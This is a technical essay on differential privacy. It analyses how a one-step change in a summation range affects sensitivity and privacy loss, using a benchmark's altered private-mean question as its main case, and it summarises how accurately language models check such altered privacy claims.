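# Why Language Models Miss Small Changes in Formal Derivations, with Summation Ranges and Privacy Sensitivity as the Main Case

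## Differential privacy, sensitivity and the task of checking a claim

Language models sometimes approve a mathematical argument because it resembles a well-known one. In *DPrivBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed models the standard method for computing a privacy-preserving average, but with one index changed so that the sum stopped at n-1 instead of n. They then asked whether the privacy guarantee held. Nearly every answer was yes, which is correct for the standard method but, according to the benchmark's answer key, wrong for the changed version.

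Whether the key is right depends on how one reads the question, so we need to work through the mathematics before judging the models. A derivation is a chain of mathematical steps from stated assumptions to a claimed result. An altered derivation is a standard derivation or algorithm in which one small edit may have changed the result. Differential privacy is a good field for studying such edits because its guarantees depend on constants. Changing the noise by a factor of two can make a true claim false, even though the two versions look almost identical.

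### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of randomised algorithms, which the field calls mechanisms. A mechanism reads a dataset and releases an answer that contains random noise. The aim is that nobody who sees the answer can infer much about any one person's data. Formally, a mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

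Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) bounds the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and about 2.72 at ε = 1. An approximate version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows rare outputs to break the bound.

The inequality has no content until someone fixes which datasets count as neighbours. They differ in one record, but there are two common ways to spell that out. Under the add/remove relation, D′ comes from D by adding or removing one record, so the dataset size changes by one. Under the replace-one relation, D′ comes from D by changing the value of one record, and the size stays the same. (Many papers call these unbounded and bounded differential privacy.)

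The choice between replace-one and add/remove determines what the guarantee protects. Under replace-one, a mechanism can publish the exact number of records without noise, as noted in the entry for *bounded differential privacy* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. Under add/remove, publishing that number violates the guarantee for every finite ε, because the output is always 100 for a dataset of 100 people and never 100 for its neighbour of 99. Kulesza, Suresh and Wang (2024), in *Mean Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy*, observe that academic work often uses replace-one to simplify the analysis, while practical systems more often rely on add/remove. A mechanism that is ε-differentially private under add/remove is 2ε-differentially private under replace-one, since replacing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, and each step changes the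 probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε.

### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

How much noise a mechanism needs depends on how far one record can move the answer. The sensitivity Δ of a computed quantity f is the largest change in it between neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbouring D and D′.

Sensitivity is a worst case over every possible dataset, whatever data the analyst holds. It does not measure how confidential the data are, and *A glossary of differential privacy terms* includes a note on this point. A count of records has sensitivity 1 under add/remove and 0 under replace-one. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity under either relation, because one income could be arbitrarily large.

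Clipping fixes this by forcing each value into a fixed interval [-C, C] before the mechanism uses it. With C = 5, a value of 7 becomes 5 and a value of -2 stays the same. Adding or removing a record then changes the sum by at most C. Replacing a record can change it by as much as 2C, which happens when -C replaces C.

The Laplace mechanism turns a sensitivity into a guarantee. It releases f(D) + Lap(Δ/ε), where Lap(b) stands for a random draw with density (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b). That density has a symmetric peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially, and the average size of a draw, ignoring its sign, is b. To see why the scale Δ/ε gives ε, write b = Δ/ε and fix any output z. The density of z is proportional to e^(−|z − f(D)|/b) when the data are D and to e^(−|z − f(D′)|/b) when they are D′. The ratio of the two is

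e^((|z − f(D′)| − |z − f(D)|)/b) ≤ e^(|f(D) − f(D′)|/b) ≤ e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

The first step follows from the triangle inequality and the next from the definition of sensitivity. A bound that holds at every output also holds for any set of outputs, as the definition of ε-differential privacy requires.

The bound is tight. If f(D) is larger than f(D′) by exactly Δ, both inequalities become equalities for every output z above f(D), and the loss is exactly ε. So if an analyst takes the sensitivity to be half its true value, the noisy number they release has a worst-case privacy loss of 2ε instead of ε.

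### Combining mechanisms

Most useful algorithms compute more than one thing from the data, and three rules cover the accounting.

Sequential composition applies when several mechanisms read the same dataset and the analyst publishes all their outputs. The privacy losses add, so two mechanisms that satisfy ε₁- and ε₂-differential privacy together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-differential privacy. If their noise is independent, this is because the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the individual probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to give e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

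Parallel composition gives a smaller total privacy loss than sequential composition but has stricter conditions. If each mechanism reads only its own part of the dataset, and the parts are pairwise disjoint, the total loss under add/remove is the largest of the individual losses. This is because an added record lands in only one part, so the outputs from all the other parts keep the same distribution. It is not enough for each part to be disjoint from the next one in the list, since parts 1 and 3 might still share a record, and two mechanisms would then read that record and incur both losses.

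*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that the rule can also fail under replace-one. A mechanism that publishes the exact size of its dataset, for instance, is harmless under replace-one. But if a dataset is split into people under 40 and people aged 40 or over, and the mechanism runs on each part, changing one person's age from 39 to 41 changes both published sizes with certainty, so no finite ε bounds the combined privacy loss.

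Post-processing is any further computation on an output that the mechanism has already released. It does not weaken the privacy guarantee if it does not use the data again, because any event about the processed result is also an event about the original output, and the inequality already covers all of those.

### The standard private mean

These rules are enough to analyse the algorithm at the centre of the main case. The task is to release the mean of n numbers under the add/remove relation. The size n is itself private there, so the algorithm needs noise on both the sum and the count. It clips every value to [-C, C], adds the clipped values from the first to the nth, and releases

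(clip(x₁) + clip(x₂) + … + clip(xₙ) + Lap(2C/ε)) / (n + Lap(2/ε)).

Adding or removing one record changes the clipped sum by at most C. The algorithm uses half of the privacy budget ε for the sum, so the Laplace mechanism requires noise of scale C/(ε/2) = 2C/ε. The count has sensitivity 1 and uses the other half, so it requires noise of scale 2/ε. By sequential composition, the noisy sum and the noisy count together satisfy ε-differential privacy. The division uses only those two noisy numbers, so by post-processing the released mean is also ε-differentially private.

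The 2 in 2C/ε comes from halving the privacy budget. It is easy to misread because the interval [-C, C] also has width 2C, which is the sensitivity of the sum under replace-one. A reader who confuses the two will get the right noise scale for the wrong reason. The privacy losses under each relation are as follows.

| Quantity | Noise scale | Sensitivity, add/remove | Cost, add/remove | Sensitivity, replace-one | Cost, replace-one |
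|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped sum, 1 to n | 2C/ε | C | ε/2 | 2C | ε |
| Count n | 2/ε | 1 | ε/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | ε | | ε |

So the standard private mean satisfies ε-differential privacy under both relations. The general conversion from add/remove to replace-one would have guaranteed only 2ε. Accounting rules give upper bounds, and a direct calculation can give a tighter one.

With C = 1 and ε = 1, both noise scales equal 2. If 1,000 records have clipped values that sum to 300, the true mean of those values is 0.3. With noise draws of +1.4 for the sum and -0.8 for the count, the algorithm releases 301.4/999.2, or about 0.3016. Removing a record with value 1 lowers the sum to 299 and the count to 999. Each change is half the corresponding noise scale, so each can shift the density of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(1/2), about 1.65. Together they can shift it by a factor of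 at most e, about 2.72, which is the limit for ε = 1.

Under add/remove, dividing by the exact n would no longer be post-processing, because the exact count comes from the data. The guarantee would fail outright. The noise in the released mean would have scale 2C/(εn) for one dataset and 2C/(ε(n-1)) for its smaller neighbour, and the ratio between two Laplace densities of different scale grows without limit in the tails.

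Kulesza and colleagues add a last step that clips the released mean to the original interval, which is again post-processing. They also describe a way to place the noise that halves the worst-case bound on the squared error. Neither refinement affects whether the plain version is private.

The standard formula sums over every record, so the order of the records makes no difference, and one can treat a dataset as an unordered collection. If the sum leaves out the last record, its value can depend on which record comes last.

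### What a checker decides

A checker may be a person, a program or a language model. Given an algorithm, the assumptions under which it runs and a claimed guarantee, the checker decides whether the guarantee holds. Wang and colleagues produce false claims from published algorithms by altering exactly one of the algorithm, the assumptions or the guarantee. For the private mean, the formula is the algorithm, the neighbour relation is one of the assumptions, and ε-differential privacy is the guarantee.

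A differential privacy claim covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output, so proving it requires an argument that covers them all, while one pair that violates the bound for some output is enough to refute it. A mechanism that adds more noise than necessary still satisfies the claim, so an edit can make an algorithm wasteful or inaccurate without making the claim false.

A checker makes a false acceptance when it calls a wrong derivation correct, and a false alarm when it calls a correct derivation wrong. Its detection rate is the share of wrong derivations that it calls wrong. No single figure is enough to judge a checker, because one that never reads the question can still score well on some measures. The harder portion of the benchmark has 125 questions, 42 with the answer yes and 83 with the answer no. A checker that always answered yes would raise no false alarms, but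 it would detect nothing and have an accuracy of 34%. One that always answered no would have a perfect detection rate and an accuracy of 66%, but it would raise a false alarm on all 42 correct claims. Wang and colleagues also report recall, by which they mean the share of true claims that a model accepts, so high recall means few false alarms and doesn't measure detection.

### Failed proofs and failed guarantees

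People make these mistakes too, and the sparse vector technique is a well-studied case. The technique takes a series of queries on a dataset, adds noise to the answers and to a threshold, and reports whether each answer is above or below the threshold. It is attractive because only the "above" reports use up privacy budget. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions, one of them their own, and found that four do not meet the ε claimed for them, although their designers had offered proofs.

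One of the four adds noise to the threshold but not to the answers. Lyu and colleagues refute its privacy claim with two queries. Let the threshold be 0, and let the true answers be 0 and 1 on dataset D and 1 and 0 on its neighbour D′. On D, the output "below, above" occurs when the threshold noise is between 0 and 1, which has a probability of about 20% at ε = 1. On D′, the same output would require noise that is greater than 1 and no greater than 0, which is impossible. Because the output is possible on D but not on D′, the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

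The mistake in the proof was subtle. To compare D with D′ on a run of "below" reports, we can raise the threshold for D′ by the sensitivity of the queries. For a run of "above" reports, we can lower it by the same amount. Each argument is sound for outputs of one kind, but a mixed output would require raising and lowering the same threshold at once, which is impossible.

Another of the four versions still satisfies a privacy guarantee, but a much weaker one that depends on c, the number of "above" reports allowed. For the counting queries to which its designers applied it, the bound is (1 + 3c)/4 times the claimed ε. At c = 50, the low end of the range for that application, the bound is almost 38ε.

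A claim can be true even if a proof of it has a gap. Work before Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' counterexample had shown only that the usual proof of parallel composition does not carry over to replace-one, so another proof might still have worked. Refutations can also contain errors. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, gave a proof that a generalised form of the technique satisfies no finite ε. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the same reasoning would also apply to their own version, which they had proved private, so it had to be wrong. Separate proofs show that variants of this kind do lack the guarantee, so a checker that accepted the faulty refutation would have reached the right answer on those variants through a bad argument.

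The same caution applies to the private mean. If an edit raises the sensitivity of the sum so that the accounting comes to 1.5ε, the proof of ε-differential privacy fails, but the guarantee may still hold. The algorithm releases only the ratio of the noisy sum to the noisy count, which may lose less privacy than releasing both values would. Showing that the guarantee fails requires two neighbouring datasets and a set of outputs whose probability under one dataset is more than e^ε times its probability under the other.

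## How a one-step change in a summation range alters sensitivity

Shifting one limit of a sum by one can double the noise a privacy guarantee needs, leave it unchanged or lower it. The effect depends on how many of the published sums contain each record. When the limit depends on the size of the dataset, the effect can also depend on the order of the records. This is the case when n is cut to n-1 in the private mean, and people can reasonably disagree about the effect there. This section therefore starts with sums over fixed positions, where the effect of changing a limit is not in dispute.

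### Block totals

Suppose a meter records one value between 0 and 1 every hour, and an analyst publishes the total for each block of m hours. The b-th total is

S(b) = the sum of xᵢ for i from (b-1)m + 1 to bm.

With m = 24, the first total covers hours 1 to 24 and the second covers hours 25 to 48. Under the replace-one relation, neighbouring datasets cover the same hours and differ in the value for one of them. That hour belongs to exactly one block, so only that block's total changes, by at most 1. The sensitivity of the list of totals is the largest possible sum of their absolute changes, which is 1. Adding noise of scale 1/ε to each total therefore gives ε-differential privacy, however many blocks there are.

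Without the "+ 1" in the lower limit, the second total covers hours 24 to 48, so hour 24 counts towards both the first and second totals. (The first total would start at hour 0, which does not exist and adds nothing.) Changing the value for hour 24 from 0 to 1 raises both totals by 1. The sensitivity is therefore 2, and the same noise gives a privacy guarantee of only 2ε.

Both the proof and the guarantee fail here because the analyst publishes the two totals separately. Suppose hour 24 has value 1 in one dataset and 0 in its neighbour. When the analyst uses the first dataset, the first two published totals both exceed their true values if both noise draws are positive, which has probability 1/4. For the totals published from the neighbour to exceed those same values, both draws must exceed 1, which has probability e^(−2ε)/4. The ratio is e^(2ε). At ε = 1, the probabilities are 25% and 3.4%,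 a ratio of 7.4, while the claim allows at most 2.7. Raising the noise scale to 2/ε restores the guarantee.

A year of daily totals covers 8,760 hours, and only 364 fall in two blocks. The other 96% still have a privacy loss of ε, so someone who tests the edited formula on an hour in the middle of the day will find nothing wrong. Moving the lower limit the other way, to (b-1)m + 2, would omit the first hour of each day. The totals would be wrong, but the sensitivity would still be 1 and the privacy claim true.

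The replace-one relation matters because it keeps each hour's reading in its place. If someone deleted the first reading and the rest moved up by one, each block would lose its first value and gain the first value of the next block. Every total could change by 1 at once, so even the unedited formula would need noise proportional to the number of blocks.

### Counting the sums that contain each record

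The block totals suggest that, for sums over fixed positions, the sensitivity is the largest number of published sums that contain any one record, multiplied by the most that one value can change. Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021), in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*, call this largest number the maximum overlap. If the sums have different noise levels, one adds the privacy losses of the sums that contain each record and takes the largest total. They note that for ε-differential privacy this is equivalent to calculating the sensitivity.

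Sequential composition covers the extreme case where some record is in every sum, and parallel composition covers the one where no record is in more than one sum. For queries that combine conditions on several attributes, such as age and postcode, Smith and colleagues show that finding the maximum overlap is NP-hard in the number of queries, so no known method is fast in every case. For sums over ranges of positions, one pass along the records is enough to find it.

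The rule also shows how badly parallel composition can fail if each part of a dataset is disjoint only from the next. In a counterexample from Wang and colleagues, every odd-numbered part is the whole dataset and every even-numbered part is empty. With ten parts, five mechanisms read every record. If each has a loss of ε, the combined loss can be 5ε instead of ε.

Under replace-one, a new value can move a record to another histogram bin and so change two counts, even if the bins are disjoint. Wang and colleagues explain in their notes on one of their questions that noise of scale 1/ε on each count then gives a privacy loss of 2ε, so the scale should be 2/ε. If the bins overlap, even 2/ε may be too little. With three identical bins covering [-1, 1], changing a value from 0 to 10 lowers all three counts by 1, and noise of scale 2/ε gives a loss of 1.5ε.

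An overlap increases the privacy loss less with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise than with Laplace noise. In the version of differential privacy designed for Gaussian noise, losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An hour that falls in two blocks instead of one therefore has its loss multiplied by √2, or about 1.41, rather than by 2 as with Laplace noise.

### Moving totals, running totals and trees

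The same error in the lower limit increases the privacy loss less when each record is in many sums. Suppose the analyst publishes a moving total of the last k hours, which at hour t covers hours t-k+1 to t. Apart from those near the ends of the series, each hour is in k totals, so the noise scale should be k/ε. If the lower limit becomes t-k, each total covers k+1 hours and each hour is in k+1 totals. With the noise scale still at k/ε, the privacy loss rises from ε to (k+1)ε/k. That is 2ε for k = 1 but only about 1.006ε for a moving week of 168 hours. The claim of ε is false in both cases, but the difference hardly matters for the moving week.

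Some edits lower the sensitivity. A running total at hour t covers hours 1 to t. If the analyst publishes this total for every hour from 1 to T, the first hour is in all T totals, and the right noise scale is T/ε. If an edit makes each sum stop at t-1, the first hour is in only T-1 totals. With the original noise, the privacy loss is then (T-1)ε/T, so the claim of ε is still true. The published figures are wrong because they are an hour out of date, but a checker that rejected every changed range as a privacy error would raise a false alarm here.

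Because noise of scale T/ε is large, analysts often publish a binary tree of partial sums instead. For T = 8, the tree contains the eight single values, four sums of two, two sums of four and one sum of all eight. Any running total is the sum of a few of these. The total for the first seven hours, for instance, is a sum of four plus a sum of two plus a single value. Each hour is in exactly one sum at each of the four levels, so the noise scale should be 4/ε.

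The likely mistake is miscounting the levels. They run from 0 to log₂ 8 = 3, so there are four. Someone who counts from 1 to 3 gets three and sets the noise scale to 3/ε, which gives a privacy loss of 4ε/3. That scale would be correct if the analyst left out the sum of all eight, which readers could still get by adding the two sums of four.

| Published sums | Edit | Most sums containing one record | Noise scale used | Loss with the edit |
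|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block totals | Lower limit one too low | 2 instead of 1 | 1/ε | 2ε |
| Moving totals, k = 7 | Lower limit one too low | 8 instead of 7 | 7/ε | 1.14ε |
| Moving totals, k = 168 | Lower limit one too low | 169 instead of 168 | 168/ε | 1.006ε |
| Running totals, T = 8 | Upper limit one too low | 7 instead of 8 | 8/ε | 0.875ε |
| Binary tree, T = 8 | One level missing from the count | 4, counted as 3 | 3/ε | 1.33ε |
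| Binary tree, T = 1,024 | One level missing from the count | 11, counted as 10 | 10/ε | 1.1ε |

### The private mean without its last record

The altered private mean differs from the standard one only in its sum, which stops at n-1. The count is still n, and the noise scales are still 2C/ε and 2/ε. Wang and colleagues justify their answer of no in the first version of their paper by saying that the change "can double the sensitivity". In the current version, they say that it doubles the sensitivity.

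Counting sums does not support this. The algorithm computes only one sum of values, and after the cut each record appears in it at most once. But the upper limit n-1 depends on the size of the dataset, so two neighbouring datasets may leave out different records, which the count does not capture.

A short calculation does. Let D have n records and let D′ be D without one of them. Write r for the clipped value of the deleted record, ℓ for the last clipped value in D and ℓ′ for the last clipped value in D′. If the clipped values in D add up to T, the shortened sum is T − ℓ for D and T − r − ℓ′ for D′. The difference between the two is

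r + ℓ′ − ℓ.

Each of the three values can be as large as C in either direction. Whether any of them cancel depends on how the order of D′ relates to the order of D.

Researchers often leave this relation unstated. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix It*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) split each of the two usual neighbour relations into an ordered and an unordered form. In the ordered form of add/remove, D′ comes from D by inserting or deleting one record without reordering the others. In the unordered form, only the number of times each value occurs matters, so two datasets with the same records in different orders count as the same. For replace-one, the ordered form compares two datasets position by position, and the unordered form again ignores order.

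By their account, theoretical work usually treats datasets as unordered under add/remove and as ordered lists under replace-one, and most software specifies neither. The choice seldom matters in theory, but it does matter for a sum that leaves out its last term.

The benchmark question is unclear about whether the dataset is ordered. The dataset appears in braces, the usual notation for an unordered collection, but its records are numbered from x₁ to xₙ. The original algorithm from Kulesza and colleagues avoids this problem because its input is a multiset (an unordered collection that may contain repeats) and its sum covers every element.

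### When the records keep their order

Suppose first that deleting a record leaves the others in the same order. If the deleted record is not the last one, D and D′ end with the same value, so ℓ and ℓ′ cancel and the change is r. If it is the last one, r and ℓ are the same value, so they cancel and the change is ℓ′. Either way, the change is a single clipped value, so the sensitivity is C, the same as for the full sum.

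We can check this with C = 1 and D = (1, 1, -1), whose shortened sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Deleting the first record leaves (1, -1), whose shortened sum is 1. Deleting the last leaves (1, 1), whose shortened sum is also 1.

The accounting for the standard version therefore still applies, and the altered algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy. It is slightly less accurate than the original because it leaves out one record, which changes the estimate by at most about C/n. The noise on the sum changes the estimate by about 2C/(εn) on average, which is twice that bound at ε = 1.

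The claim also holds under replace-one if the records stay in their positions. Replacing any record but the last can change both the full sum and the shortened sum by 2C, and replacing the last record does not change the shortened sum. The total loss is therefore still ε.

This result depends on how the algorithm divides its noise. In another benchmark question, whose correct answer is yes, the algorithm keeps the full sum and adds noise of scale (C+1)/ε to both the sum and the count. This is enough noise under add/remove, because the sum and count together change by at most C + 1. Under replace-one, only the sum changes, but it can change by 2C. The privacy loss is then 2C/(C+1) times ε, which exceeds ε whenever C is greater than 1, so the choice of relation can make the claim false even when the range is unchanged.

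### When the algorithm sets the order

An algorithm can also accept an unordered dataset and arrange the records itself before computing the sum, for example by sorting them from smallest to largest. Deleting a record from a sorted list leaves the others in order, so the sorted versions of D and D′ differ only by one deletion. The previous argument therefore applies, and the guarantee of ε holds.

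It also holds if the algorithm shuffles the records into a uniformly random order, although two separate shuffles could put different records last. We can prove this by pairing each order of D with the order of D′ that remains when the deleted record is removed. For example, if D contains a, b and c, and a is deleted, then abc, bac and bca pair with bc, and acb, cab and cba pair with cb. In general, each order of D′ has exactly n partners, so removing the record from a uniformly random order of D gives a uniformly random order of D′.

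Within each pair the two lists differ by one deletion, so the probability of any set of outputs S differs by a factor of at most e^ε. Write M(σ) for the algorithm's output when the records are in the order σ, and σ′ for the partner of σ. Averaging over all orders of D gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = average of Pr[M(σ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · average of Pr[M(σ′) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The same pairing gives the bound with D and D′ exchanged. Casacuberta and colleagues prove more generally that if a program shuffles its input at random before computing a function, the program's sensitivity for unordered datasets is no larger than the function's sensitivity for ordered ones. They recommend shuffling to fix software whose results depend on the order of the data.

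### When neighbours arrive in unrelated orders

The claim fails if D and D′ can arrive in unrelated orders and the algorithm does not reorder them, because then none of the three values in r + ℓ′ − ℓ has to cancel. If all values lie in [0, C], the change is largest when r and ℓ′ are C and ℓ is 0, which gives 2C. If they lie in [-C, C], as in the benchmark question, ℓ can be -C and the change can reach 3C. In the earlier example, D = (1, 1, -1) has a shortened sum of 2. Deleting the first record and listing the other two as (-1, 1) gives a shortened sum of -1, a change of 3.

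With a sensitivity of 3C, noise of scale 2C/ε gives a privacy loss of 1.5ε. The count adds ε/2, so the total under the accounting rules is 2ε. This is only an upper bound on the loss from the released ratio, so to disprove the claim we still need an output event that violates it.

Suppose C = 1 and ε = 1, and D contains 20 records in this order: two 1s, seventeen 0s and one -1. Its shortened sum is 2. D′ is D with one of the 1s deleted and the remaining 19 records listed with -1 first and 1 last, so its shortened sum is -1. We compare the probabilities that the released estimate is above 0.5 for D and for D′, writing A for the noise on the sum and B for the noise on the count.

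- For D, (2 + A)/(20 + B) > 0.5, which means A − B/2 > 8.
- For D′, (-1 + A)/(19 + B) > 0.5, which means A − B/2 > 10.5.

(This rearrangement assumes that the noisy count is positive. It is negative with a probability below 0.004%, too small to affect the result.) A has scale 2 and B/2 has scale 1, and the probability that A − B/2 exceeds a positive number a is

(4e^(−a/2) − e^(−a))/6.

The result is about 1.22% for D and 0.35% for D′. The first is 3.5 times the second, but ε = 1 allows a factor of at most 2.72. The altered algorithm is therefore not ε-differentially private under this reading.

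The violation does not depend on these particular numbers. For any t between 0 and C, the estimate is above t when A − tB exceeds tn minus the shortened sum. Replacing D with D′ lowers tn by t and lowers the shortened sum by 3C, so the noise has to exceed a threshold that is 3C − t higher. The noise on the sum has scale 2C/ε and tB has the smaller scale 2t/ε, so far from zero the probability falls at the slower rate, as e^(−εx/(2C)). For large n, the ratio of the two probabilities approaches

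e^(ε(3C − t)/(2C)).

Since t is less than C, the exponent is always greater than ε.

Low estimates give an even larger ratio. For an estimate below -t, the smaller count and the smaller sum both make the event more likely on D′, and the exponent becomes ε(3C + t)/(2C). The exponent approaches 2ε as t approaches C, so the bound from the accounting rules is tight. Under this reading, the sensitivity of the sum triples and the privacy loss of the whole algorithm doubles. If the values lie in [0, C], the exponent for low estimates is ε(2C + t)/(2C), which is still more than ε.

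The claim also fails under replace-one if the two datasets can be listed in unrelated orders. Replacing a 1 in D = (1, 1, -1) with -1 and listing the result as (-1, -1, 1) changes the shortened sum from 2 to -2. The change is 4C, and the privacy loss is 2ε.

### Order in real software

Unrelated orders can arise in practice. For example, a program may store records in a hash table, which may list them in a very different order after it grows to fit one more. Order can then affect even the full sum from 1 to n, because computers round as they add.

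Casacuberta and colleagues give an example with about 25 million records, each equal to 1 or 2, and a sum held as a 32-bit floating-point number. Two thirds of the records are 1s. If the 1s come first, the computer gets the correct total of 33,554,432. If the 2s come first, the running sum is 16,777,216 after the last 2, and from there the format can represent only even numbers. Adding each remaining 1 gives a value halfway between two representable numbers, which the computer rounds back down, so the final total is half the correct one. Adding or removing a record should change this sum by at most 2, but reordering the same records changes it by almost 17 million.

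The reordering attack worked on privacy libraries from Google and IBM and on OpenDP, Chorus and PINQ, all of which set their noise using the textbook sensitivity. An attacker would need a system that reorders records based on the data, and the demonstrations used contrived datasets. Even so, the libraries did not provide the advertised guarantee. The maintainers said they were working on the problem.

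### Judging the answer key

The answer to the n-1 question is yes if the records arrive as a list and deletion preserves their order, or if the algorithm sorts or shuffles them. It is no only if D and D′ can arrive in unrelated orders, an assumption the question does not include. The best argument for no is the convention that add/remove datasets are unordered, but an unordered collection has no last element, so the formula is meaningless until the records are put in some order.

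The stated reason, that the sensitivity doubles, is also wrong under all of these readings for values in [-C, C] under add/remove. The sensitivity either stays at C or becomes 3C. It is exactly 2C in a slightly different algorithm, where the sum stops at a fixed position. Casacuberta and colleagues study this kind of cut as a way to keep sums from growing too large for a computer's number format. Suppose the sum always covers the first 99 records, regardless of dataset size. Deleting one of the first 99 from a dataset of 100 moves the last record into the sum. One value leaves and another enters, so the sum can change by 2C even when the order stays the same. If the denominator still uses the true count, the loss can approach 1.5ε and the claim is false.

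In the benchmark's formula, however, n is the size of whichever dataset the algorithm receives, so the sum covers 99 records of a 100-record dataset and 98 of a 99-record one. One more sentence would give the question a definite answer. The answer would be yes if that sentence specified that deleting a record leaves the others in sequence, and no if it specified that the records in neighbouring datasets may be in any order.

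## How often models accept altered privacy claims

The n-1 question is one of 713 in DPrivBench, so its doubtful answer key barely affects the overall scores. The strongest models almost never accept a false textbook claim, but they accept roughly one in ten false claims from the research literature. They also accept a few altered derivations nearly every time.

### How the benchmark produces false claims

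The textbook set has 588 questions. Wang and colleagues started with 49 functions of n numbers between 0 and 1, which GPT-5 proposed and they filtered. They worked out each function's sensitivity by hand under the replace-one relation. A plain sum has sensitivity 1, while the sum of the distances from the mean has sensitivity 2(n-1)/n, which is harder to find because changing one value also moves the mean. They combined every function with six mechanisms and wrote two versions of each question, one with the right amount of noise for the claim and one with half that amount. For the Laplace mechanism, halving the noise gives a privacy loss of exactly 2ε, so those labels are certain.

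Three of the 49 functions have sums that stop at n-1. One adds up |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁|, the absolute differences between consecutive values. Every value except the first and last appears in two terms, so the sensitivity is 2. Getting this right requires counting overlaps but not spotting anything unusual, because n-1 is the natural limit when there is no xₙ₊₁.

The other 125 questions, about two thirds of them false claims, come from research papers on 18 topics, such as private model training and quantile estimation. The edits are small, as in the questions on objective perturbation, which trains a model privately by adding a random term to the training objective. The original objective includes a penalty λ‖w‖² on large parameters w. One false version changes the penalty to (λ/2)‖w‖², which is easy to overlook because many textbooks write the penalty that way. Another drops the requirement that the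 parameters come from a convex set, and a third states a privacy guarantee of ε/2 instead of ε.

These labels are less certain than the textbook ones. Published privacy bounds are upper limits, so the claim of ε/2 is false only if the algorithm loses more than that on some pair of datasets. In June 2026 the benchmark's maintainers also had to correct the noise constants in two of their own questions, though the labels stayed the same. A note with one question gave the sensitivity of a sum of clipped gradients as √2 instead of 2. Replacing a gradient of length 1 with a perpendicular one of the same length changes the sum by √2, but replacing it with its opposite changes the sum by 2.

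Wang and colleagues sort the false claims into eight types. Some describe an algorithm that adds too little noise, change a necessary step, or state too strong a guarantee for a valid algorithm. Others change an assumption, treat a private dataset size as public, or let something unprotected, such as a stopping rule, depend on the data. The rest state something impossible in principle or repeat a mistake from the literature.

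Models make several of these mistakes when they write private programs themselves. In *DPCheatSheet* (Chu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote 15 programs for averages, z-scores and analyses of variance, and none met the required guarantee. One program added noise to a sum but divided it by the exact count, so the mean was not private. Another used ε = 1 for each of seven product types, for a total of 7.

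In DPrivBench, the models had to explain their reasoning and then answer yes or no. They had no tools, so they could not test a claim by running code. Each model answered every question five times. The first version of the paper covers eleven models, and the revised version adds GPT-5.4-High, GPT-5.5-High and Gemini-3.1-Pro ("High" refers to the reasoning effort). The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from 24 April 2026.

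### Textbook mechanisms

GPT-5-High averages 0.995 accuracy on the textbook set, or about three wrong answers in 588. Gemini-3-Pro averages 0.923, and the other nine models range from 0.565 to 0.841. Most of the variation comes from the choice of mechanism.

| Mechanism | Average of 11 models | GPT-5-High | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian, zero-concentrated privacy | 0.901 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
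| Gaussian, Gaussian privacy | 0.782 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.691 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Permute-and-flip | 0.641 | 0.996 | 0.939 |
| Report-noisy-max, Laplace noise | 0.570 | 0.998 | 0.645 |

All six rows use the same functions. A model that gets the Laplace questions right can evidently work out the sensitivities, so its lower scores in the later rows suggest that it applies the wrong noise rule.

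Report-noisy-max chooses the best of several candidates by adding noise to each one's score and publishing only the name of the winner. Replacing one record can lower the top candidate's score by Δ and raise another's by Δ, which changes the gap between them by 2Δ. The noise scale should therefore be 2Δ/ε.

Suppose Δ = 1 and ε = 1, and one of two candidates leads by 10 points in one dataset and by 8 in its neighbour. With noise of scale 2, the other candidate wins with probability 1.2% in the first dataset and 2.7% in the second. The ratio is 2.3, within the limit of e^ε ≈ 2.72. With noise of scale 1, both probabilities are below 0.1%, but their ratio is 6.2, which exceeds the limit, so the claim is false.

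The false version halves the noise, leaving exactly the amount the ordinary Laplace mechanism would require. A model that applies the ordinary rule therefore accepts both versions, since the true one has more than enough noise. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they read the models' answers. They describe every model except GPT-5-High as scoring near or below 0.5, although Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 score about 0.64.

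A model that answered yes every time would score exactly 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.359, so it must have made errors besides accepting false claims. It may have rejected true claims or ended without a clear verdict. The benchmark's software, *DPriv-Bench* by erchiw, has a separate code for responses without a clear verdict.

### Research-level claims

For the research set, Wang and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of accepted claims that are true). GPT-5.5-High has the highest F1, at 0.829, and an accuracy of 0.882. Gemini-3.1-Pro has an F1 of 0.810 and an accuracy of 0.875. For comparison, always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.503, and always answering no would give an accuracy of 0.664.

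F1 doesn't count correct rejections of false claims, so it is a poor guide to how often a model misses an edit. But the published figures are enough to calculate the approximate rates of false acceptance and false alarm shown in the table.

| Checker | F1 | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-High | 0.829 | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.810 | 8% | 21% |
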